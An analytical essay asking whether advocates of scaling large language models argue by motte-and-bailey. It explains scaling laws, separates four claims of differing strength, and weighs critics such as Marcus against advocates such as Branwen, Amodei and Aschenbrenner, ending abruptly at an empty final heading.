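# Motte-and-bailey charges against advocates of scaling large language models

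## What the charge says and how to test it

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Since about 2020, their developers have improved them largely by scaling, which originally meant making the model bigger and training it on more text with more computing power. Some researchers and executives expect scaling to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary.

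Critics say that advocates of scaling promote the bold claim that bigger models will become AGI with nothing fundamental added, but when challenged defend only the modest claim that bigger models keep improving. Critics call this a motte-and-bailey, after a type of medieval castle. Advocates reply that their view always had room for new ideas and that the bold claim is a straw man. The charge is about how advocates argue, so finding out whether scaling works would not settle whether the charge is fair.

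### Shackel's doctrine

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), which names several rhetorical manoeuvres he found in postmodernist writing. He took the image from castle-building. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp, where nobody would live by choice. The bailey is the good land around it, protected by a ditch that can stop a small number of attackers. When many come, the owners retreat to the tower until the besiegers give up, then move back out. In an argument, the bailey is the position its holder wants but can only lightly defend, and the motte is the safe, dull position the holder withdraws to when pressed. Shackel thought a doctrine of this kind survives only through "systematic vacillation" between the two. He took the bold claims in his own examples to be false, but a claim can be a bailey without being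 false if its holder cannot defend it well under attack.

Scott Alexander popularized the idea in a 2014 Slate Star Codex post, *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*. One of his examples is a quack healer who tells people that a treatment cures cancer. When faced with evidence that it doesn't, the healer answers that patients need hope and that even a placebo can help them feel cared for, which is hard to deny. Once the sceptic has gone, the healer goes back to telling less knowledgeable patients about the cure. Alexander argues that the trick works, even though it looks obvious when described this way, because people usually debate something vaguer than a specific proposition. If the question is whether quackery is acceptable, the answer about hope is at least relevant.

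Many people call the motte-and-bailey a fallacy, but Shackel objected to this in a 2014 post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, because a fallacy is an invalid argument and a doctrine is a body of propositions, not an argument. The move doesn't always involve equivocation either, since a person can pass from the bold propositions to the modest ones without changing the meaning of any word. A motte-and-bailey doctrine does make fallacies easy, however. In the crudest, "Motte, therefore Bailey", someone offers the arguments for the modest claim as if they supported the bold one. In a scaling version, someone would conclude from the steady improvement of language models that scale alone yields AGI. This step is tempting because the evidence for the modest claim is unusually good.

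### Loss and scaling laws

That evidence comes from measurements of how well models predict text. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, use the example "the cat jumped on the", after which a reader can guess a good deal about the next word. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, consists of making such predictions over an enormous body of text, which nobody has to label because it already contains the correct next tokens. The model starts with random parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A learning algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable.

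Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts, and researchers compute it on text that they kept out of training, so that memorising does not help. For each token the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave it a probability of one half pays 0.69. At one tenth the penalty is 2.30, and a model that was certain and right pays nothing. Loss is the average of these penalties over n tokens:

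L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Some writers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L and carries the same information. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity. He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a very good predictor on a very large body of data.

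Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power used in training (compute). In a power law, each tenfold increase in the input multiplies the output by the same factor. Fitted formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the depth or width of the network hardly mattered within a wide range. Later that year, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, followed the compute trend for another two orders of magnitude and reported little or no departure from it.

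The essayist Gwern Branwen used the compute formula in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay of 2020 on what GPT-3 implied, to estimate where the curve would go next:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second, kept up for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, which gives

L = 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 2.57 × 0.675 ≈ 1.73

and for a model with a thousand times as much compute

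L = 2.57 × 3,640,000^(−0.048) ≈ 2.57 × 0.484 ≈ 1.24

A thousandfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by about 28%, and the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token rises from about 18% to about 29%. A single doubling of compute lowers the loss by a little over 3%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise puts the effect of doubling the model or the dataset at only a few percent. The returns diminish predictably, and engineers rely on this. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin explain, they choose a design using small models and trust the curve to hold for the large one.

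Loss is still falling. OpenAI has published figures for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from these figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the decline since early 2026 has been about seven times as fast as from 2022 through 2025. Unlike a scaling law, though, these figures track loss by date rather than by scale. A company may change its methods and data as well as its budget between models, so we can't tell from the decline alone how much of the gain came from scale.

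The formula converts an amount of compute into an average penalty and has no term for abilities such as translation or planning. Researchers have to test for those separately, as the GPT-3 team did. Their model had a loss of about 1.73, and its results at that loss varied widely between tests. It scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, where the previous best was 68.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions, it scored 79.3%, while a specially trained model scored 85.6%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 29.9%, against 44.5% for a system that could look things up. The LAMBADA score also varied with the number of worked examples in the prompt, from 76.2% with none to 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several.

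The team did report that lower loss had brought consistent gains across a broad range of language tasks, and their test scores mostly rise with model size. But they learned this from the tests, and it does not follow from the scaling law. Branwen calculated that another thousandfold scale-up might cut the loss by nearly 30%. He asked what capabilities that would bring and answered "I don't know." He knew of nobody else who did.

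Models can also gain abilities while their pretraining loss stays the same. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post of November 2026, Ivanov compared reasoning models with published parameters whose underlying pretrained versions predicted text equally well. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Much of such a gain presumably comes from what developers do after pretraining, for instance reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to how well it did. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, but it does show that pretraining loss alone does not determine a model's ability.

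### Four claims that go by one name

"Scaling works" can therefore mean several things. Four of them matter for the charge, and they run from the safest to the boldest.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Loss claim | Loss keeps falling predictably as training grows | Whether any particular ability follows |
| Capability claim | Larger training runs keep making models more useful and more able | How far the improvement goes |
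| Scale-plus-ideas claim | Scaling, together with further research advances, will reach AGI | Which advances, and how many |
| Scale-alone claim | Enlarging the existing kind of model and training, with no further fundamental idea, will reach AGI | When, and at what cost |

The claims are ordered by how much they commit a speaker to. A stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones, since a model might become more capable while its loss stayed the same, as Ivanov's comparison suggests. The largest step is from the capability claim to the scale-plus-ideas claim, because the first describes a trend and the second predicts where it will lead. The next step, to the scale-alone claim, looks smaller, but most of the dispute is about it. That step depends on what counts as a "fundamental idea", which people seldom define.

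The scale-plus-ideas claim is also an unusual motte. Shackel's motte is a truism that nobody wants to settle for and no opponent would bother to deny, but many people deny that scaling plus research will produce AGI. An advocate who retreats to this prediction has conceded something but still holds a position that needs defending. Retreating to the loss claim concedes much more. When a critic alleges a motte-and-bailey, it therefore helps to ask which two of the four claims the critic has in mind.

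Published labels make this harder, because authors use "weak" and "strong scaling hypothesis" for different pairs of claims. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "weak" for the loss claim and "strong" for a sharper version of the capability claim, that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They consider the strong hypothesis unfalsifiable as it stands. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the strong version is close to the scale-alone claim, provided that researchers have already found an architecture that scales. The weak version, which Branwen attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, is that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece can then scale. It belongs with the scale-plus-ideas claim and is bolder than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's strong hypothesis. Someone who says they accept "the weak scaling hypothesis" may therefore mean either that the loss curve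 will continue or that AGI is on its way.

### Four conditions

For the charge to hold against someone, four things must be true of that person.

1. They asserted the bold claim, which here is the scale-alone claim.
2. Under challenge, they defended only a weaker claim.
3. They presented the two as the same view.
4. Afterwards they kept or resumed the bold claim.

The quack healer meets all of them. Accusers most often skip the last one, although both Shackel's castle and Alexander's retelling end with the owners returning to their land. It also takes the most work to establish, because it requires dated statements from before, during and after a challenge. "Kept" covers the person who never stops making the bold claim but switches between it and the weaker one depending on the audience, as the healer does with patients and sceptics. The list leaves out motive. Shackel wrote of "deceitful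 trickery", but people also slide between a strong and a weak version of a belief without noticing, and dated quotations are much better evidence of what someone said than of what they intended.

The charge does not apply to a researcher who once said that scale would suffice, now says that it will not, and admits the change, because the researcher has not presented the two views as one. A harder case is someone who makes the bold claim one year and a modest one some years later, never mentions the shift, and never returns to the bold claim. Critics may fairly complain of a lack of candour, but the charge still fails because it requires a return to the bold claim.

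If the accused never made the bold claim, the critic is attacking a straw man. In his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander describes a close relative, the weak man, in which the critic makes a position easier to attack by letting a real but unrepresentative holder of a foolish view stand for everyone. He credits a friend with pointing out that this is the reverse of a motte-and-bailey, in which someone replaces a weak position with a strong one to make it easier to defend. Two people who know both terms can accuse each other indefinitely, as often happens in the dispute over scaling. Alexander advised dropping the contested word and arguing about the substance, which here means asking which of the four claims somebody made.

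Disagreement among different people is harder to rule out, and Shackel and later writers differ on whether a group can fairly face the charge. Shackel argued on Practical Ethics that people who declare their adherence to one doctrine can, even if some of them only ever state the bailey and others only the motte. Otherwise, believers could keep advancing the bold version under cover of their respectable colleagues. The post *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes a problem with this. Suppose one group always makes a sensible claim, a second always makes a wild one, and a third switches between them. A member of the first group who proves that they have long been moderate will be told that this is just the motte, and nothing they could say would count against the accusation. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* adds that a large online argument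 produces the pattern without any strategy behind it, and with several slightly different mottes and baileys at once. In *Mob and Bailey*, the LessWrong writer Screwtape presents a conversation in which a man called Bob alternates between patience and insult, then removes the inconsistency by assigning the insults to a second speaker. Screwtape recommends picking one person and asking what that person believes.

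Shackel's paper contains a case of each sort. He quotes the physicist Alan Sokal, who had written a parody of postmodernism, for the bold doctrine that no external world exists independently of human beings. He quotes the literary scholar Stanley Fish, who was defending sociologists of science, for the modest doctrine that people construct only their accounts of the world. The charge would hold against Fish personally only if he had also denied the external world, and the paper quotes no passage where he does. Shackel has a stronger case against Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, because they are responsible for both versions. They called their book *The Social Construction of Reality* and explained early in it that they meant the construction of belief.

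Advocates of scaling have no membership list or agreed set of beliefs, so the charge is most secure against a named person with a record of dated statements. A charge against the whole camp needs further evidence, such as moderates who benefit from the excitement their bolder colleagues create and will not contradict those colleagues. One reader who replied to *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* proposed testing this by asking the moderate to tell their own side publicly that the bold claim is false.

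## The critics' case: a bold claim sold, a modest claim defended

In its strongest form, the critics' charge is that AI companies spend more than they earn and have to keep raising funds, which they do by promising AGI. The companies expected AGI to come from scale, and "scale is all you need" became a slogan popular enough to be sold on T-shirts. When a critic objects that the models still invent facts and reason badly, defenders answer that many people find them useful and that each new model beats the last. This is hard to dispute, but it is a much smaller claim. Once the critic has gone, the companies promise investors AGI again.

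No single critic makes this whole case. The account of the slogan and the money comes mostly from *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, wrote for Fortune. Anna Rogers, a researcher in natural language processing, reports the reply about usefulness in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026). Neither critic calls it a motte-and-bailey.

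### Explicit uses of the label

Hardly anyone in this dispute does use the term, and the clearest example is a comment on an internet forum. In August 2025 readers of Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, discussed an article by Breunig (2025) on the limits of the "bitter lesson", a much-quoted principle of AI research. In the thread, *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), one commenter suggested that people repeat the principle so often because its meaning slides. The commenter called this a "moot-and-castle argument", which another reader corrected, and listed four meanings that people give to the lesson:

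- General-purpose algorithms that scale will beat algorithms that aren't like that.
- The simplest algorithm of this kind will win, at least over time.
- Neural networks will win.
- Large language models will reach AGI with just more resources.

The last of these is the scale-alone claim. The first only compares two ways of doing research, so someone could accept it and still think language models are a dead end. A person who moved between the two claims would fit Shackel's image well. But the comment doesn't name anyone, and the four meanings may come from four different groups of people.

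Others in the thread made a similar complaint without using the label. One recalled that the original essay had challenged established opinion and that its author had no serious financial stake in the outcome. The commenter said people now cite it as if it guaranteed that language models from a handful of American companies would beat every other approach. Another asked how much of the enthusiasm came from those who sell computing power. A third pointed out that the essay never explains how to tell a computational "hack" from a real architectural breakthrough, although today's models depend on one such breakthrough, the transformer. The scale-alone claim has the same gap because it doesn't define "fundamental idea".

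In another Hacker News discussion, a commenter used the term against Marcus, accusing him of replacing a strong claim about language models with a weaker one. Neither commenter accused a named advocate of scaling.

### The bitter lesson and its two readings

The principle comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. A researcher who assumes computing power is fixed has few ways to improve a program besides adding human knowledge to it, but far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

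In a passage that Breunig quotes, Sutton says researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and gives them personal satisfaction. Progress then usually levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who instead scaled up search and learning. His examples include chess, where researchers had spent years trying to encode human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching an enormous number of positions.

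Sutton's essay leaves room for researchers to invent new methods. His second point, which the reading notes *The bitter lesson of AI research* reproduce, is that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only "meta-methods", general procedures that can discover this complexity. Someone has to devise those procedures, and Sutton does not claim that anyone already has the right ones.

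Rogers distinguishes two readings of Sutton's lesson. On the soft reading, approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. On the hard reading, which comes close to the scale-alone claim, scale is all you need. The hard reading has circulated among investors as well as researchers. In a blog post on whether more scale would make language models reliable enough for legal work, the venture capital firm USV asked whether Sutton's essay could be read this way, but did not endorse the reading.

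Sutton's recent remarks show how far apart the two readings are. On a podcast in September 2025, quoted by Rogers, he said it was "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge, and he wondered whether systems that learn from experience would supersede them. According to Scientific American, he maintains that the lesson still applies to today's AI and that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is probably a mistake. Someone can therefore hold the soft reading firmly and doubt that language models will be enough, so an advocate who cites the bitter lesson has not yet made the scale-alone claim.

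Rogers doubts that language models fit even the soft reading. A chess program can generate games by playing, choose which positions to learn from, and get information of uniform quality, whereas a language model needs human-written text and its developers must take what exists. Synthetic text doesn't remove this dependence, she argues, because the model that produces it also learned from human writing. In her view, scaling has made AI more dependent on human knowledge. If she is right, the history of chess and Go supports the scaling of language models less than people who invoke Sutton tend to assume.

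However, Rogers also gives evidence against the motte-and-bailey charge. She doesn't think many researchers in her field are "seriously committed" to the hard reading, because the models' faults are too obvious: they get facts wrong, pick up spurious patterns, and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from the text they are processing. As a critic of the current approach, she has no reason to make its advocates look moderate. If few researchers hold the bold claim, few can be retreating from it. But this is her impression of one field in 2026. She didn't survey researchers, and her remark doesn't cover company executives or what researchers believed when GPT-3 was new.

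### Marcus's account

Marcus thinks that the bold claim was real, powerful and wrong. In a 2022 post on his Substack, he called it "scaling-über-alles" and defined it as the hypothesis that AGI might arise from larger scale without fundamental new innovation, which is almost exactly the scale-alone claim. He granted in the same post that larger models had kept doing more impressive things, and thought this was much of the reason the bolder hypothesis was so popular.

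In a Fortune article of February 2025, he estimated that about half a trillion dollars had been invested on this premise. He wrote that virtually the whole generative AI industry rested on it, and that Stargate, a data centre project of OpenAI and its partners, would add another half trillion, largely on the same premise. In November, in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, he gave a back-of-envelope estimate of roughly a trillion. He also explained why investors might keep backing scaling whatever they believe about AGI. Venture capitalists collect a fee of about 2% on the money they manage, so they earn money from very large bets even when the bets fail. In December 2025, in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, he called the claim the dominant view of the previous half decade and wrote that it had shaped research, investment and even government policy.

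Marcus also says that people are now giving up the view without being very open about it. In Fortune he writes that times have "quietly changed" and that OpenAI had "implicitly acknowledged" that bigger clusters and more data would not by themselves produce GPT-5. The organisers of one of his talks similarly write, in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, that the "just scale it" hypothesis is "quietly being abandoned". Fortune (2025) reported a related change of tone that August, when GPT-5 disappointed many people and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed away from the term AGI.

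Some of this change was public. In Fortune, Marcus gives the example of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said at a company event that scaling laws are empirical observations, not physical laws, and that some scepticism was healthy. Marcus's *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* cites both Nadella and Google's Sundar Pichai as saying that new breakthroughs would probably be necessary. Marcus still finds no admission of error. A reader who commented on the December post wanted someone to ask Altman and Elon Musk how they had changed their way of analysing the field now that their framework had failed. That would be a fair question to anyone who had made the bold claim, but most of Marcus's account describes people who were wrong and won't say so, and silently dropping a claim does not meet the fourth condition.

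### The quotations he offers as proof

This whole account depends on its first condition, that particular people made the scale-alone claim. Marcus's strongest example is Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who wrote in May 2022 that it was "all about scale now".

Marcus quotes Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. The forecast gives a date but doesn't mention how AI would get there, and Marcus says only that it "seemed to flow" from the scaling premise. He also quotes an unnamed commentary, which says that merely adding computing power will produce a machine superintelligence, and the Stanford Natural Language Processing Group, which described the 2023 strategy of OpenAI, Anthropic and others as simply scaling up until they reached AGI. Both passages state the scale-alone claim plainly, but attribute it to others. The Stanford group knows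 the field well, so its description is some evidence that the belief was common, though it cannot show that a given company or executive held it.

The December post describes Altman as "a huge proponent" who likened scaling laws to laws of the universe and bet his company on the idea. Taken alone, the comparison shows great confidence that the curve will continue but leaves open whether it will reach AGI.

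Marcus writes at length about the ridicule he received for *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, his March 2022 article. Altman wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI was not hitting a wall. Denying that progress had stopped was the natural answer to that headline, but it amounts to making the capability claim, which does not imply that scaling will bring human-level AI. LeCun himself said before leaving Meta that scaling language models would not do so, as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

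The spending is ambiguous in the same way, because a company that expected only better and more profitable products from larger models would also build data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many developers and investors treat scaling laws as useful guidance for major investment decisions, which supports Marcus's view that scaling directed the money. But they could do so based on the capability claim alone.

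Other critics have also had trouble finding the bold claim in print. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that systems of cooperating AI agents are a better route to AGI, attributes to DeepMind the view that scaling a single model is enough. It quotes a sentence from a 2022 paper on the multi-purpose model Gato, which says that scaling data, compute and parameters can yield an agent that handles many tasks and adapts to more with little extra data. This is a bold claim about what scaling can achieve, but an agent capable of "a large number of tasks" may still fall well short of AGI.

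### Three complaints in one

Critics often combine three complaints that need different evidence. The first is that advocates switch between a strong claim and a weak one, the second is that they have changed what "scaling" means, and the third is that they present predictions that scaling laws do not cover as if they were as precise as the laws. If each complaint were true of some speaker, it would meet the four conditions as follows.

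| Complaint | Asserted the bold claim | Defended only a weaker one when challenged | Presented the two as one view | Kept or resumed the bold claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding between claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing what "scaling" means | Only if the speaker made it in the old sense | Often | Yes, unless the speaker announces the change | Not if the speaker stays with the new sense |
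| Borrowing the precision of scaling laws | Yes, if the speaker concludes that scale alone yields AGI | No | Yes, in treating evidence for one as evidence for the other | Yes, if the speaker never gave it up |

Only sliding is a full motte-and-bailey. Rogers describes something like its second step when she says that people who point out problems with language models often hear that they are "just hating LLMs, which so many people find useful". She calls this a straw man and answers that usefulness is a separate question, since much older and weaker models were useful too. If someone who gave this reply had earlier said that scale was all we need, the reply would be a retreat to the capability claim. But Rogers doesn't say who gives it or what else they believe.

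The closest thing to the full charge appears in a summary of an interview Marcus gave at a software conference in 2026. In that summary, *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), Antithesis, the company that hosted him, says AI firms have "quietly begun adopting symbolic methods" while publicly maintaining that scaling alone will work. Symbolic methods manipulate explicit rules and symbols, as ordinary computer programs do. Marcus has long wanted to combine them with neural networks, and *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, makes the scholarly case for doing so against the "scaling is all you need" hypothesis.

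The first half of this has some support. Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that leading developers now connect their models to Python interpreters and other tools for running code. The second half needs a quotation from a firm that still promises AGI from scale alone, and the summary has none. It is also hard to reconcile with the festival's description of the same hypothesis as "quietly being abandoned", because firms that have abandoned a claim are not maintaining it in public. Even if the summary is right, it describes a gap between what firms say and what they build. The second condition also requires somebody to have defended a weaker claim in an argument.

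The complaint about the word "scaling" arose when developers began to use more computing power to let models reason before they answer, which is called inference scaling or test-time compute. Willison (2024), summarizing an essay on whether AI progress was slowing down, described a new dominant narrative that the scaling of models was dead and inference scaling had replaced it. Marcus compared the substitution to a shell game in an article that OODA Loop excerpts. An advocate who once promised AGI from larger models, and who now says that "scaling" is on course because models reason for longer, is using the same word for a different claim, which could mislead people badly. But the advocate usually stays with the new meaning, so the fourth condition is not met. Nadella openly named test-time compute as the next thing to scale, so he did not present the two kinds of scaling as the same.

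Marcus made the third complaint as early as 2022. He argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that the scaling laws concern predicting words, not the deep comprehension that true AI would require, and that they are observations which might not hold forever. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing on Normal Tech, likewise think people misunderstand what is predictable about scaling. Inferring AGI from the scaling laws is an example of Shackel's "Motte, therefore Bailey". Someone who tells every audience, every year, that the scaling laws guarantee AGI makes this error without ever retreating to the modest claim.

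People can easily move from the claim that scaling will keep delivering gains to the claim that those gains will be sufficient for general intelligence, because the two are so often discussed together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) clearly separates the two questions, then groups the optimistic answers into a single "continuation and sufficiency" position. It introduces that position with the fact that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, which is evidence only for continuation.

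Sources disagree about how far the scaling laws apply beyond loss. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports measurements in which falling loss did not bring equal gains in every kind of task. The *International AI Safety Report* supports a broader claim, that tenfold increases in training compute tend to improve performance by a predictable amount across diverse tasks. It does not extend that claim to the value users get, citing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although its technical gains were consistent with scaling laws.

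Marcus blurs the same distinction when he describes the research. In Fortune he writes that OpenAI's 2020 paper claimed to establish that "simple equations governed performance" and reported a "power-law with model size, dataset size, and the amount of compute". In the paper's abstract, the loss follows the power law, but Marcus's quotation omits the word "loss". The simple equations describe how overfitting depends on model and dataset size, and how training speed depends on model size. Kaplan and his colleagues made a claim about loss, which Marcus's paraphrase turns into something closer to the claim about capability.

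## The advocates' case: new ideas were always part of the view

Advocates say critics struggle to find the scale-alone claim in print because hardly anyone made it. On their account, the people who expected most from scaling also expected better algorithms, new kinds of training and some surprises, so mentioning these now repeats their earlier view and is not a retreat. Anyone can add "and a few new ideas" to a forecast after a model disappoints, so this reply is most persuasive when it rests on what people wrote while scaling was going well.

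### Branwen's essay of 2020

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the fullest early statement by an advocate, Branwen attached a condition to the strong version. "Once we find a scalable architecture", he wrote, we can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. He meant an architecture, or plan for connecting a network's units, that works fairly uniformly across different problems, as he thought the brain does.

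The condition supports the advocates' case less than it seems to. His examples of scalable architectures were self-attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, and convolutions, which were common in image recognition. Both existed when he wrote, so the field had already met the condition. He also thought that the main advantage of transformers was efficiency, and that recurrent networks, an older design, would probably have worked too.

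His comments on GPT-3 support the advocates' case more. He considered it an old approach with known flaws, some of them major. He answered the question of whether GPT was part of AGI with "Not the whole picture, but a big part." He expected engineers to build models like it into larger systems as components that supply an understanding of language and the world.

He then sketched such a system. Its core was a transformer 100 times as large as GPT-3, trained on 100 times as much data, including video, photos and robotics data as well as text, with some supervised learning from labelled examples. An agent built on this transformer would learn and plan like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and work on thousands of tasks such as coding. Branwen posed all this as a question about what people might soon be discussing, and gave no date for it. In October 2025 he added a note to the passage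 saying "Roughly, yes." So at least one prominent advocate had agents and reinforcement learning in mind years before people worried that larger language models were disappointing.

But the same essay contains one of the boldest statements of the case. Branwen writes in his opening summary that, according to the hypothesis, scale is the secret of AGI, and intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms" applied to diverse experience at a scale then out of reach. He presents this as a radical theory that a few pioneers had held, and writes that they had been right and that he had been wrong to be highly sceptical of them in 2004. He had thought that abstraction might need an entirely different architecture, but set that doubt aside because of GPT-3.

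The scale-alone claim has two parts. The first is that developers need only enlarge the existing kind of model and training, and the second is that they need no further fundamental idea. Branwen rejects the first, because the agent he imagines is a different sort of system from GPT-3. He comes close to accepting the second, because every part of that agent already existed in some form and the remaining work was to combine the parts and enlarge them. Critics misread him if they say he promised AGI from a bigger GPT-3, but they are about right if they say he thought AGI required no undiscovered principle. The passage on MuZero would be a poor answer to that second criticism.

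He made both claims again two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022). He attributed the progress of deep learning "almost entirely" to hardware and better use of it, but he also predicted that the largest models would stop gaining parameters for a while, because new scaling laws implied that developers had trained the existing ones too little for their size. He expected more from techniques such as inner monologue, in which a model reasons in words before it answers. He also forecast at least one "who ordered that?" shift, comparable to the sudden arrival of diffusion models, which now produce many AI-generated images.

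Many researchers now name continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training ends, as a missing idea, but Branwen expected it to happen naturally if developers kept training a large model on new data. He has since noted that research still strongly supports this but that nobody uses it in practice yet. In hindsight, he also thinks the unforeseen shift was the launch of ChatGPT, which was more a commercial shock than a new scientific idea.

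### Amodei's seven ingredients

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dates his own view to 2017. He described it in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview published by Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei had written a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which covered AI in general, including robotics and game-playing, at a time when language models were only one line of research among several. He recalled listing seven things that matter:

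- the amount of raw computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
- how long training lasts
- an objective that can "scale to the moon", such as predicting text or, in reinforcement learning, reaching a goal
- two items to do with normalization and conditioning, which keep the calculations stable as a large network trains

The fifth item is the one that helps advocates, because if reinforcement learning was on the list from the start, Amodei did not have to widen his view when companies began to spend heavily on it. He now reports that performance on a wide variety of tasks rises steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, much as it did with pretraining, and he regards both as instances of the same hypothesis.

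Amodei was recalling this nine years later, and the dates don't quite fit. He says GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in 2018. He did tell Patel he thought they had discussed the document in their previous interview, three years before. The LessWrong review *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* also judges that his account is not a "retcon", a story revised to fit later events.

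Even so, Amodei is a weak example for the claim that new ideas were always part of the view. In his summary of the document, all the cleverness, techniques and calls for a new method don't "matter very much". The list allows for better data and a better objective, but he treats the rest of research as minor. Now that pretraining and reinforcement learning are both in place, his 2026 position is about as close to the scale-alone claim as any named advocate's.

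This doesn't show that the charge fits Amodei. Patel put to him an objection, loosely attributed to Sutton, that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn how to use Excel or a web browser. Someone retreating to a motte would have answered that the models keep getting better. Amodei instead granted that there was a real puzzle, since models train on trillions of words and people see far fewer, and guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and kept a little doubt for work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

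He did use weaker claims when discussing software engineering, but he told Patel that they were weaker than what he believed. This is nearly the reverse of presenting two claims as one. An advocate who makes a bold claim and defends it under questioning may be badly wrong, but he hasn't used a motte-and-bailey.

### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

Aschenbrenner (2024), in the essay *Situational Awareness*, gave research a much larger and more explicit part. He argued in June 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken models from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's in four years, and he expected another step of that size. He divided the expected progress into three parts:

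- Computing power would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold.
- Algorithms would become more efficient at about the same rate, so that a given amount of computing power achieved more.
- "Unhobbling" would release abilities that models had but could not use well. Examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, reasoning step by step, and access to tools.

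The first two multiply into what he called effective compute. Over four years the rates give

computing power: 10^(0.5 × 4) = 100 times
algorithms: 10^(0.5 × 4) = 100 times
together: 100 × 100 = 10,000 times

Research therefore accounts for half of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress stopped, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to a hundredfold one. These estimates are uncertain, and *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives a wide range of three to six orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold to a millionfold, which also includes gains from unhobbling.

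Aschenbrenner's prominent forecast of AGI is very good evidence for the advocates' reply because it relies on gains from new algorithms, includes an estimate of their size, and predates the late-2024 talk of a slowdown. He also admitted that algorithmic progress might slow and that limits on data might prove severe.

A critic can still object that Aschenbrenner names no discovery that has to happen for his forecast to come true. He wrote that the forecast needs "merely trend extrapolation of straight lines", and one of those lines is the rate at which researchers make algorithms more efficient. Many small efficiency gains could add up to a hundredfold improvement without any of them being a fundamental innovation in Marcus's sense, and unhobbling by definition draws on abilities that the model already has. Aschenbrenner therefore comes close to the scale-alone claim if the standard for a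 fundamental idea is demanding, though on an easier standard he plainly makes the scale-plus-ideas claim.

### Hassabis and Brown on what is missing

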